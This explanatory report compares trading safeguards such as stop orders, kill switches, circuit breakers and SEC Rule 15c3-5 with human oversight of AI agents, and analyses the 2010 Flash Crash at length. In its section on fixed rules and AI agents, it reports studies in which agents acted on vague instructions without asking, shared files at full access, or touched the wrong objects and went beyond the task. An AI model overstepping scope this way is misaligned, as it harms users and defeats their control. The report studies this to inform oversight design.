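# Where Human Decision Ends and Automated Execution Begins: Algorithmic Trading and the Oversight of AI Agents

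## What a person decides when a machine acts on a conditional instruction

Conditional delegation means giving a machine an instruction that it carries out when stated conditions hold, without asking again. A thermostat and a bank's standing order both work this way. Stock markets have relied on it for decades. Investors leave brokers orders that take effect only at a certain price, and banks and trading firms use programs to time and size long series of trades. The person or firm the machine acts for is called the principal.

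People now delegate to AI agents as well. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal given in ordinary language, such as repairing a fault in a program or booking a trip. Markets have a longer record of what can go wrong. Regulators have studied the crash of 2010 and the 45 minutes in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital made trades it never intended, and have written rules in response. To understand either event, one has to know which decisions people had made before the machine acted and which they could still make afterwards.

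### A stop-loss order

Suppose an investor owns 100 shares trading at $100 each and wants to limit a possible loss. The investor leaves a stop-loss order with a broker to sell if the price falls to $90. In the August 2026 version of the guide *Understanding Order Types*, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stress that the $90 is only a trigger. When the price reaches it, the order becomes a market order, an instruction to sell at the best price available at that moment.

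An investor who places a stop order decides which shares to sell, how many, what price triggers the sale, and how long the order stands, but not the price the shares sell for. Unless the investor asks for something else, the order normally lapses at the end of the trading day. If an order to sell 100 shares is triggered at $90 but the best remaining buyers offer $84, the investor receives $8,400 instead of $9,000. A stop-limit order also sets a minimum price. With a trigger of $90 and a limit of $88, no share sells below $88, but if the price drops straight past $88, the investor still holds the shares and keeps losing money as the price falls.

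The same instruction can trigger at one broker and not at another, because some brokers use the price of the last completed sale and others use quoted prices. The SEC's staff advise investors to ask their broker which it uses.

An investor can cancel a stop order until the price triggers it. The sale then generally happens at once, leaving no time to ask why the price fell, so a dip of a few minutes produces the same sale as lasting bad news. SEC staff warned in an earlier *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders that a brief dip can lead to a sale well below that day's closing price. The investor accepts this risk so that the shares can be sold without anyone watching the price.

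### Five points at which a person can decide

There are five points at which a person can decide what a machine does. The table shows them for the stop-loss order and for a hypothetical errand for an AI agent: "When the client confirms Thursday's meeting, book me a hotel near their office for under $150."

| Decision | Stop-loss order | AI agent booking a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Contain the loss on 100 shares | A room near Thursday's meeting |
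| Writing the conditions | Sell when the price falls to $90 | Book once the client confirms |
| Setting limits | Optional: no sale below $88 | Under $150, one booking |
| Approving a particular action | None | Optional: the traveller confirms before the agent pays |
| Stopping the system | Cancel before the trigger | Interrupt the agent or withdraw its access to the card |

A condition, which determines when the machine acts, is easy to confuse with a limit on how far it may go once it does. The investor in the example wrote a precise condition but set no limit on price, so the $84 sale counts as correct execution.

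Software engineers have begun to list much the same decisions for AI agents. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that development teams leave these decisions in prompts and tool settings, where nobody reviews them. They propose a written policy that states the goal, the criteria for success and when the agent must give up, such as after a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. The policy also sorts actions by how much freedom the agent has. In their worked example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists unaided. It may draft discharge instructions, but they need a clinician's approval. Signing a discharge order is always outside its limits, whatever anyone tells it. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tried the scheme on a working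 system, so it is better evidence of which decisions designers think people need to make than of how much harm those decisions prevent.

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each action before the machine takes it. "Human on the loop" means that a person watches the machine work and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress on autonomous weapons, records a looser military sense of "in the loop" that includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no further human input once an operator has selected the target and launched them. Such a missile is rather like a stop-loss order, which a person places in advance and a machine executes without further approval.

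Many arrangements fall between the two phrases. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user of an AI agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. The paper treats the choice among these roles as a design decision, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. It also raises the concern that approvers who have stopped paying attention may grant requests without considering them, and that an agent may misjudge which of its actions are consequential enough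 to ask about.

### Reaction time

Someone who has the power to stop a machine still needs time to use it, and the machine keeps acting in the meantime:

actions taken before a stop = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty program sends 50 orders a second. A supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice, 120 to conclude that the program is at fault and 20 to shut it down. By then the program has sent 50 × 200 = 10,000 orders. If each one buys 100 shares at $20, the firm has spent $20 million. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at two orders a minute, would have sent six or seven. If the supervisor took 60 seconds instead of 120 to reach that conclusion, the program would still have sent 7,000 orders.

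An AI agent may work far more slowly than a trading algorithm, say one action every five seconds. But if it runs overnight and nobody checks it for eight hours, it takes 5,760 actions in that time.

A limit does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts. If the firm's systems refuse every order after the 500th, the total is 500 however slow the supervisor is. Requiring approval for each action gives even more control in principle, since nothing happens without consent, but it slows the machine to human speed. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each order can clear 12 a minute, while the program in the example produces 3,000. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it advises organisations to require approval at selected checkpoints.

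Stopping the system also does not undo what it has already done. The firm in the example still owns $20 million of stock it did not want, and must sell it at whatever price the market offers. It might ask the exchange to cancel the trades, but it cannot count on that. The Senior Supervisors Group, which brings together financial supervisors from ten countries and the European Union, noted in its *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) that trading venues have different rules for cancelling erroneous trades, and urged senior managers to learn them in advance. For AI agents, IMDA gives permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible actions, which are among the actions it wants a person to approve beforehand.

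### Orders, blocks and switches

Large trades usually involve two layers of order. A fund that wants to sell a million shares gives its broker a parent order for the whole trade. A program then sends the market a stream of smaller child orders, perhaps 2,000 of them at 500 shares each. People decide on the parent order but not on each child order. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, a trader can tune the algorithm to trade more or less aggressively, within certain boundaries, while the algorithm itself generates the orders in response to market signals.

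Firms therefore use pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the market. Some are hard blocks, which enforce a limit somebody set earlier and which the person placing the order cannot override. Others are soft blocks, which display a warning and hold the order until that person chooses to continue. A soft block returns the decision to the person who may have just made a mistake.

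A kill switch, which EU trading law calls "kill functionality", immediately cancels a system's outstanding orders or halts its activity. In the formula, it shortens only the time to stop, since somebody or something must still notice the trouble and decide to act. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in one security or a whole market when prices move beyond a set limit. It applies to every participant, including those whose systems are working properly, and gives them all time to notice and decide.

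The Senior Supervisors Group recommends several such controls at different stages, from before an algorithm's launch through the response to an incident, so that one control may catch an error that another misses.

AI agents have counterparts to some of these. An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person's permission to take a particular action. In systems that let agents shop, a mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions.

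### Fixed rules and AI agents

Anyone can read a fixed rule's conditions before it runs, even if the rule adjusts itself. In a trailing stop order, the trigger follows a rising share price at a set distance and doesn't move when the price falls. With a distance of $1 and a peak of $24, the order triggers at $23. The investor never specified $23, but anyone with the rule and the price history can calculate it.

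An investor who understands a rule can still be surprised by its effects, because they depend on what other investors have done, which the rule itself doesn't show. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, warns its customers that when many of them choose similar trigger prices, a stop order may execute far from its own trigger price. The orders all become market orders at once and compete for the same few buyers.

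An AI agent also judges for itself whether a condition holds and what the instruction means. If the client in the hotel example writes, "Thursday should work," the agent has to decide whether the client has confirmed. It also has to decide whether "under $150" includes tax. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, separates wording that has several reasonable readings from requirements that the user left out. The tax question is one of ambiguous wording. Whether the traveller needs a refundable booking is an omitted requirement, and the agent will settle it one way or the other when it books a room.

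Short technical instructions are also open to interpretation. Programmers often leave a coding agent a note such as "Use pnpm", which is one of several tools for installing JavaScript packages. The note might forbid only npm, the tool pnpm most obviously replaces, or it might forbid every rival. *ContextCov* (2026) describes software that turns such notes into automatic checks. Its designers chose the strict reading, so the software blocks every rival unless a developer makes an exception. This turns an ambiguous note back into a fixed rule but causes some needless refusals.

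Agents do not reliably ask when they are unsure. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a user who asked an agent to share notes with someone the user barely knew, without specifying a level of access. The agent left the setting at "Full Access" and sent them. Five test cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026) contained contradictory demands or verbs with more than one practical meaning. For example, "clear" notifications could mean archive them or delete them. No model pointed out the problem before acting. Where the result was harmless, the model had happened to choose the less risky reading, which the researchers call "safety-by-luck". In another case, an agent made the opposite mistake and asked for an account number it did not need.

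Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 kinds of routine software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, from fully explicit to very vague, without changing the correct action. In the runs where an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent. Including the runs where the agent held back, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

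The result depended most on whether the instruction identified its target. When the target was unambiguous, agents did exactly what the user intended in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6% when the instruction was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

These rates do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues tested small or older models, made most of the instructions vague on purpose and switched off confirmation prompts. The experiment does isolate what happens when the principal writes loose conditions and nobody approves individual actions. The same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding software and in 10.5% inside a rival program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's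 software gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions. If they are right, the people who build the software around a model help decide how often it consults the user.

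## The 2010 Flash Crash and a selling rule with no price limit

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. Some shares briefly traded for a penny.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary. The report centres on an unnamed fund manager that used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on a day when buyers were already scarce. MarketWatch noted that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

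### A sale of 75,000 contracts

The fund manager was selling E-Minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100, according to *The Flash Crash*, a study of that week's trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Whoever sells a contract gains if the index then falls. The fund manager owned a large portfolio of shares and sold the futures as a hedge, so that gains on them would offset losses on the shares.

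Investors were nervous that day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow was down about 2.5%. Waiting orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The market had lost liquidity, meaning it could absorb less selling before the price fell.

According to the staff, a customer can carry out a sale of this size by hiring an intermediary, entering the orders by hand, or using an execution algorithm that takes account of price, time or volume. In the staff's words, the customer is choosing "how much human judgment is involved". The fund manager chose an algorithm. Starting at 2:32 p.m., the algorithm targeted sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration.

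The same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6 the whole sale took about 20 minutes, which raised the average pace from fewer than 250 contracts a minute to about 3,750.

### How trading volume set the pace

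A volume target makes sense in ordinary conditions. Heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy, so a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down. When trading slows, the program sells more slowly too. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the fund manager's orders on these grounds, describing them as designed to adapt to the market's liquidity. But volume can also be high because the same contracts are traded many times in a minute, without anyone wanting to keep them.

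The rule was:

sales this minute = 0.09 × volume last minute

Suppose 10,000 contracts normally trade each minute. The program sells 900 in its first minute, which brings the volume to 10,900, so it sells 981 in the next. If nothing else changes, its sales level off at about 989 a minute.

Now suppose that high-frequency traders buy everything the program sells. These are firms whose programs trade very often and keep only small holdings. They resell the contracts to one another, and each contract changes hands ten more times within the minute. Other trading stays at 10,000.

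| Minute | Program sells | Resales | Other trading | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| 2 | 1,791 | 17,910 | 10,000 | 29,701 |
| 3 | 2,673 | 26,730 | 10,000 | 39,403 |
| 4 | 3,546 | 35,460 | 10,000 | 49,006 |

The program's sales have almost quadrupled, even though no new investor has arrived to buy. In this example, each contract sold creates 11 contracts of volume. If each created about 11.1 (1 ÷ 0.09) or more, the program's sales would grow without a ceiling until the order ran out.

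The high-frequency traders can't keep buying until then, because they end up holding everything the program has sold. In the example, they own 5,364 contracts after three minutes. In the real market, Kirilenko and colleagues found, such traders never held more than about 4,000 between them on any of the four days studied. Once they reach their limit, they have to sell to somebody else at whatever price attracts a buyer, in competition with the program.

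Much the same happened on May 6. High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers of the program's contracts, and they accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while trading nearly 140,000 in total, a third of the market's volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

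In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 net. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume called for the program to sell another 2,430, about twelve times these traders' net purchases. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds to its low of 1056. By then, the waiting orders to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32.

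### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic stopped all E-Mini trading for five seconds on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place the contract trades. Stop Logic pauses the market when stop orders would move the E-Mini's price by more than six index points. It guards against a chain reaction in which one triggered sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next.

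Five days after the crash, CME Group's executive chairman described the chain to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Several sellers had driven the price down to 1062.00. A stop order to sell 150 contracts at that level took the price to 1058.25, which triggered another order for 150 contracts at 1059.00, and that sale took the price to 1056.00. That June, the company's chief executive added in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders sold about 400 contracts. Those contracts were worth about $21 million at those prices, a tiny amount compared with the $4.1 billion sale, but almost nobody was left to buy them.

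During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. An auction matches the waiting orders at a single price, whereas in continuous trading a sell order that arrives just before the buyers trades at whatever bid is left. The first price after the pause was 1056.75, and within three minutes the contract was trading at 1097.

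The staff concluded that the pause gave selling pressure time to ease and buyers time to return. That is plausible, but the pause may not have been the only cause of the recovery. Duffy also testified that several firms had started buying again as the price reached 1056, while CME Group was urging other exchanges to adopt the same safeguard. SPY, the main fund that tracks the S&P 500, had no such pause and also recovered, though firms that trade on price gaps between SPY and the futures would have pulled it up along with the futures.

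Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate a crash. To the extent that the pause worked, it did so by giving other firms' systems and traders time to place orders. It did not stop the fund manager's program, which went on selling until about 2:51. The program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes, at roughly 7,000 a minute compared with 2,700 before the low. Prices rose rapidly despite the faster selling because buyers had returned.

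### Stop-loss orders and penny trades

A separate crisis in individual shares started at about 2:45 and outlasted the one in futures. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved beyond set thresholds, so that people could assess the situation before resuming. The systems stopped as intended, and people had to decide what to do next. They worried that their price data might be wrong, that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with unwanted positions, or that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about.

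Many firms stayed out or offered to buy fewer shares. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks, since volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each firm had good reason to let a person take over, but because so many did so at once, some stocks had no buyers left.

Falling prices also triggered investors' stop-loss orders, and the resulting sales pushed prices down further. Some of these orders reached placeholder bids known as stub quotes. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price even when they did not want to trade, so they posted quotes as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

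The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share, which it applied to the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and to Accenture at 2:46:10. Both shares kept falling. Donohue believed that orders had gone to other trading venues that were not bound by the pause. Regulators began to close this gap that June with coordinated pauses in single stocks.

Over 98% of the shares sold between 2:40 and 3:00 traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, were at prices at least 60% away, and the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed that evening to cancel them. Trades with smaller losses stood, so an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half the earlier price got no relief. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW,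 reported many trades at badly depressed prices.

### The dispute over the cause

The staff gave the fund manager's sale a leading role in the crash. Their first lesson was that a large automated sale can set off extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, put less weight on the sale. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, Chilton (2010) wrote, "There was no one culprit," and also pointed to bad news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets.

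CME Group objected the day after the report came out. It said that the fund manager's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the manager sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the fund manager accounted for less than 5% of sales.

The 1.3% figure is weak evidence because it compares a 20-minute sale with a whole day of trading. The 5% figure is a better argument, but it has two problems. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current trading would drop to 4.5% even as it sold more contracts than before. The 5% figure is also based on a total that includes every resale between high-frequency traders, treated the same as a sale by an investor who wanted to exit the market.

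Net figures avoid this second problem. According to the staff, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 were around two-fifths of that net selling and exceeded the 30,000-contract gap between sellers and buyers. These figures make it hard to treat the sale as a minor detail, but they don't prove that prices would have held without the program, since some of the buyers may have come only because the price had fallen.

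Kirilenko and colleagues examined a separate question, the role of high-frequency traders, using records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade from May 3 to May 6. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, and compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

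The relationship changed for the market makers during the crash, but for the high-frequency traders it was the same as on the three days before. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Other traders absorbed most of the excess selling. They could take on more contracts, probably because they were selling shares against the futures they bought.

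Slides on an early version of the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, state that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash, but the published paper draws no causal conclusion from its comparison of holdings and prices. Its findings also do not rule out that these traders made the crash worse by behaving as usual, since their sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a further large fall in prices. The study is not independent support for the staff's account of the futures market, because that account drew on a preliminary version of the study.

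Researchers have also disagreed about how the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues cite an analysis by the data company Nanex, which argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately and only offered contracts for others to buy. If so, it is harder to explain how the program pushed the price down. But they also cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

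Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Fortune (2015) reported that this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy. On May 6 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

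Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a civil court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted in the civil order that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash. His program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders in the E-Mini.

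The timing suggests that Sarao was not the main cause, because he cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC also alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days, nearly all of which passed without a comparable crash. Orders that never trade don't add to volume, so they could not have directly sped up the fund manager's sales, but they may well have lowered prices and discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon.

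Earlier investigations were not well equipped to determine how much this mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they could see almost none of Sarao's activity on May 6. Donohue told regulators in June 2010 that the exchange had so far found no evidence of improper activity in its review of a period with more than three million system messages.

### What the fund manager decided

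People at the fund manager decided to sell 75,000 contracts that afternoon, using an algorithm with a single setting of 9%. Other traders' activity, rather than a decision by the firm, produced the pace of 3,750 contracts a minute, and some of that activity did not reflect any wish to own the contracts. The firm also set no price limit, so the price depended on whoever was still buying. As in the earlier example of the investor whose shares sold at $84, the machine correctly carried out the instruction it was given.

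The trade-press columnist Rob Daly thought the crash came down to a badly timed trade that "could have happened to anyone", but in *The Telltale Trade* he questioned the wisdom of putting so large an order through a "fire-and-forget algorithm". Someone watching the program would have had little time to intervene, because the steep part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes. If a supervisor had taken three minutes to notice, decide and stop the program, it would have sold another 8,000 contracts at its average pace before the low.

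The exchange automatically refused any single order for more than 2,000 contracts, to catch typing errors, and any order priced far from the market. It also checked traders' credit. The SEC required similar checks of stockbrokers in a rule it adopted that November. The fund manager's child orders passed the exchange's checks because they were small, reasonably priced and within its credit limits. Only the parent order was unusual, and the people who had written it were best placed to limit it.

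The firm could have capped the program's pace. At no more than 500 contracts a minute, the program would have sold about 51,500 by the time E-Mini trading stopped at 4:15 p.m., leaving the rest of the hedge for later. Or the firm could have set a minimum price. With a floor at 1100, the program would have stopped selling partway through the steep fall and could have resumed before 3:00, when the contract was back at about 1113. But nobody knew at 2:45 that prices would recover. If prices had kept falling, a floor would have left the firm without the rest of its hedge when it needed it most.

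## The US market access rule and limits that stop an order automatically

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires stockbrokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The SEC had proposed it that January, more than three months before the Flash Crash, mainly because of the practice of unfiltered or "naked" access.

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so an investor's order is sent under a broker's identifier, a code that identifies the member responsible for it. By 2010 many brokers were letting fast-trading customers use that code themselves. Some of these customers' orders still passed through the broker's systems, while others went straight to the exchange. In unfiltered access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, and the broker might not know what its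 customer was trading and had no means of stopping it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that contains and explains the market access rule, cites an estimate that unfiltered access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the proposal, put the figure between 10% and 38%.

Customers wanted unfiltered access because checks take time, and some trading systems were responding in less than a millisecond. The SEC worried about how much a faulty program could do before anyone noticed. In its example, a malfunctioning program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. With a credit limit of $5 million, the broker's system would block the program after 833 orders, in less than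 a second.

### Why the broker is the gatekeeper

The SEC estimated that the rule applied to about 1,375 brokers and dealers. Most were exchange members, and the rest traded on or ran alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match orders. The rule covers both a firm's own trading and its customers' trading, but it places no duties on customers, even those who wrote the algorithm.

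Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers and bore the immediate financial risk if a customer could not pay. Some had relied only on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC rejected this practice because a customer in charge of its own limits would in effect be "policing itself".

Several firms argued that exchanges should run the checks, since an exchange can treat every incoming order alike. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but kept the main responsibility with brokers. If a customer trades on five exchanges, its broker can add up the total, while each exchange sees only the orders sent to it. The SEC also expects the broker to review each customer's finances and trading patterns before setting a limit, which an exchange is poorly placed to do.

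The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker can decide to change a limit, and its staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time. A broker may buy the software from a vendor or use an exchange's, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer. Customers can add their own tighter limits, but the broker can't rely on those limits.

The one exception is that a broker may delegate certain regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the investor better. That customer might, for instance, monitor the investor's account for insider trading. The broker that provides the access can't delegate credit limits or blocks on erroneous orders, and it remains responsible for all the checks, including those it delegates.

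### One order through the checks

Suppose a fund's program sends an order to buy 4,000 shares for up to $50.50 each when the quoted price is $50. The order is worth up to $202,000. The broker has given the fund a $1 million credit limit, and the fund's earlier trades and waiting orders have used $700,000 of it. The settings in the table are invented because the rule lets each broker choose its own numbers.

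| Check | Broker's setting | This order | A case the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 5,000 shares | 4,000 shares | A million-share sale sent as 2,000 orders of 500 shares |
| Price | Within 5% of the quote: $47.50 to $52.50 | $50.50 | A run of sales, each at a slightly lower price than the last |
| Repetition | At most 10 identical orders a second | No other copies | A faulty program that changes the size by one share each time |
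| Credit | $300,000 remaining | Uses $202,000 | Many small losses, if each sale frees up the credit again |
| Regulatory | No trading halt; fund and user authorised | Passes | Manipulation spread over many orders that look lawful |

The order passes every check and leaves the fund with $98,000 of credit. If the program sent the same order again by mistake, it would pass the repetition check, since two copies are within the limit of ten, but the credit check would block it.

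The price check can catch mistakes that the size and credit checks can't. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and neither is large, so the error shows up only in a comparison with the quoted price. But the quoted price moves, so a series of orders can push it down a long way without any of them breaching the 5% band. If ten sales in a row each trade 4% below the latest quote, and each sets the next quote, the price falls from $50 to about $33.

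For the credit check, brokers must count orders when a customer enters them, not when they trade. Some firms had asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a customer can build up a large exposure in moments. To accommodate firms whose orders mostly go unfilled, the SEC lets brokers use a statistical model to discount waiting orders according to their likelihood of trading. If a firm has $10 million of orders waiting and 5% of them usually trade, its broker might count only $500,000. The discount is least reliable in a crash, when all of the firm's waiting orders to buy may trade at once.

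The credit limit covers the customer's combined trading on all exchanges. A broker can divide a $1 million limit into, for example, $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't move unused credit from one exchange to another. With that split, the fund's $202,000 order would fail at every exchange, even if the fund had not traded all day.

A credit limit may also fail to stop a steady loss. Suppose the broker applies the limit only to the shares the fund currently holds, and a faulty program keeps buying 4,000 shares at $50.05 and selling them at $49.95. Each round loses $400 and leaves the fund with no shares. After a thousand rounds the fund has lost $400,000 but has never used much more than $200,000 of credit at once.

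The regulatory checks apply existing law to each order. For example, the broker's system must block orders during a trading halt and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. It must also give access only to people and accounts that the broker has approved. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they can look for manipulation later. They often have to wait, because spoofing of the kind Sarao admitted to becomes visible only as a pattern across many orders.

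### Types of limit in the futures industry

Rule 15c3-5 covers securities, not futures such as the E-Mini. For futures, the industry's trade association describes the usual limits in FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024). They include several that the SEC's rule does not spell out:

- **Maximum order size.** Traders, brokers and exchanges each set their own. If nobody has set a limit for a product, the system should refuse the order.
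- **Maximum position during the day.** This caps how much a trading system can accumulate, counting orders that have not yet traded.
- **Price tolerance.** The system rejects orders priced too far from the market.
- **Repeated executions.** After a strategy has traded and re-entered the market a set number of times, the system disables it until an authorised person turns it back on.
- **Message rate.** A cap on messages per second stops a program from flooding the exchange, but it should never block a cancellation, since that would prevent a firm from withdrawing a mistake.
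- **Market data.** The system blocks orders when the incoming prices look out of date or implausible.

The limit on repeated executions would stop the program that keeps buying at $50.05 and selling at $49.95. FIA wants trading firms to set this limit themselves because the right number depends on the strategy. That is sensible, but the firm that wrote a looping program then also sets the control best suited to stopping it.

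FIA and the SEC also differ on credit. The SEC requires a credit check before every order. FIA argues that credit controls have to work after trades happen, because a customer may use several brokers and no single system has complete information in time. It wants limits on size, price and position to be the main defence against errors. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a cap on a customer's position also limits how much the customer can owe.

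FIA says its recommendations apply equally to AI. This makes sense for a cap on order size, which works the same way whatever produced the order. It is less clear for a limit on repeated executions, because an AI agent might vary its orders enough that no strategy or order appears to repeat.

### Cost, delay and false rejections

Nearly all of the 47 comment letters on the proposal supported its aim, but many objected to the details. The SEC estimated that the average broker would spend about $51,000 on technology at first and $47,300 a year after that. One firm put the cost of building a system at roughly $750,000, and another at more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages, and that most brokers already had most of the controls. That explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the SEC's estimate was only about $270,000 even for a broker starting from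 nothing.

Small trading firms warned that the delay from the checks would ruin strategies that depended on speed, and one commenter said it "could destroy the business model" of some access arrangements. The SEC largely accepted this objection. It acknowledged that some small firms might trade less, smaller brokers might merge and investors might pay more to trade, but judged that the benefits of ending unfiltered access outweighed these harms. It also pointed out that no broker could offer unfiltered access any longer, so small brokers would not be alone in losing the speed advantage. To avoid needless delay, it required only one layer of checks per order and exempted most routing between exchanges from a second full set.

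Commenters also feared that the checks would reject good orders. A customer may have sound reasons to send several identical orders in quick succession, and a filter can't easily distinguish these from orders caused by a malfunction. The SEC answered that controls need only be "reasonably designed", so brokers could take account of each customer's normal trading. It gave the same answer to several other objections.

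This flexibility also has a drawback, because brokers that compete for active traders have a reason to set their limits high. Customers notice every good order that a broker rejects, but a limit that is too high causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

### Limits set too high

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2013, over Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012. Several later cases involved brokers that had controls but set them loosely or let others set them.

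The clearest example is the SEC's 2016 case against Merrill Lynch, which paid $12.5 million. The SEC found that the firm had set some limits so high that they were useless. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or roughly 63 days of normal trading. The SEC linked the firm's weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

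In 2014 Morgan Stanley paid $4 million after it raised a small brokerage's daily limit from $200 million to $500 million and then to $750 million without properly looking into why the brokerage wanted to trade more. A trader at the brokerage, Rochdale Securities, was using its market access through Morgan Stanley to buy Apple shares without authorisation.

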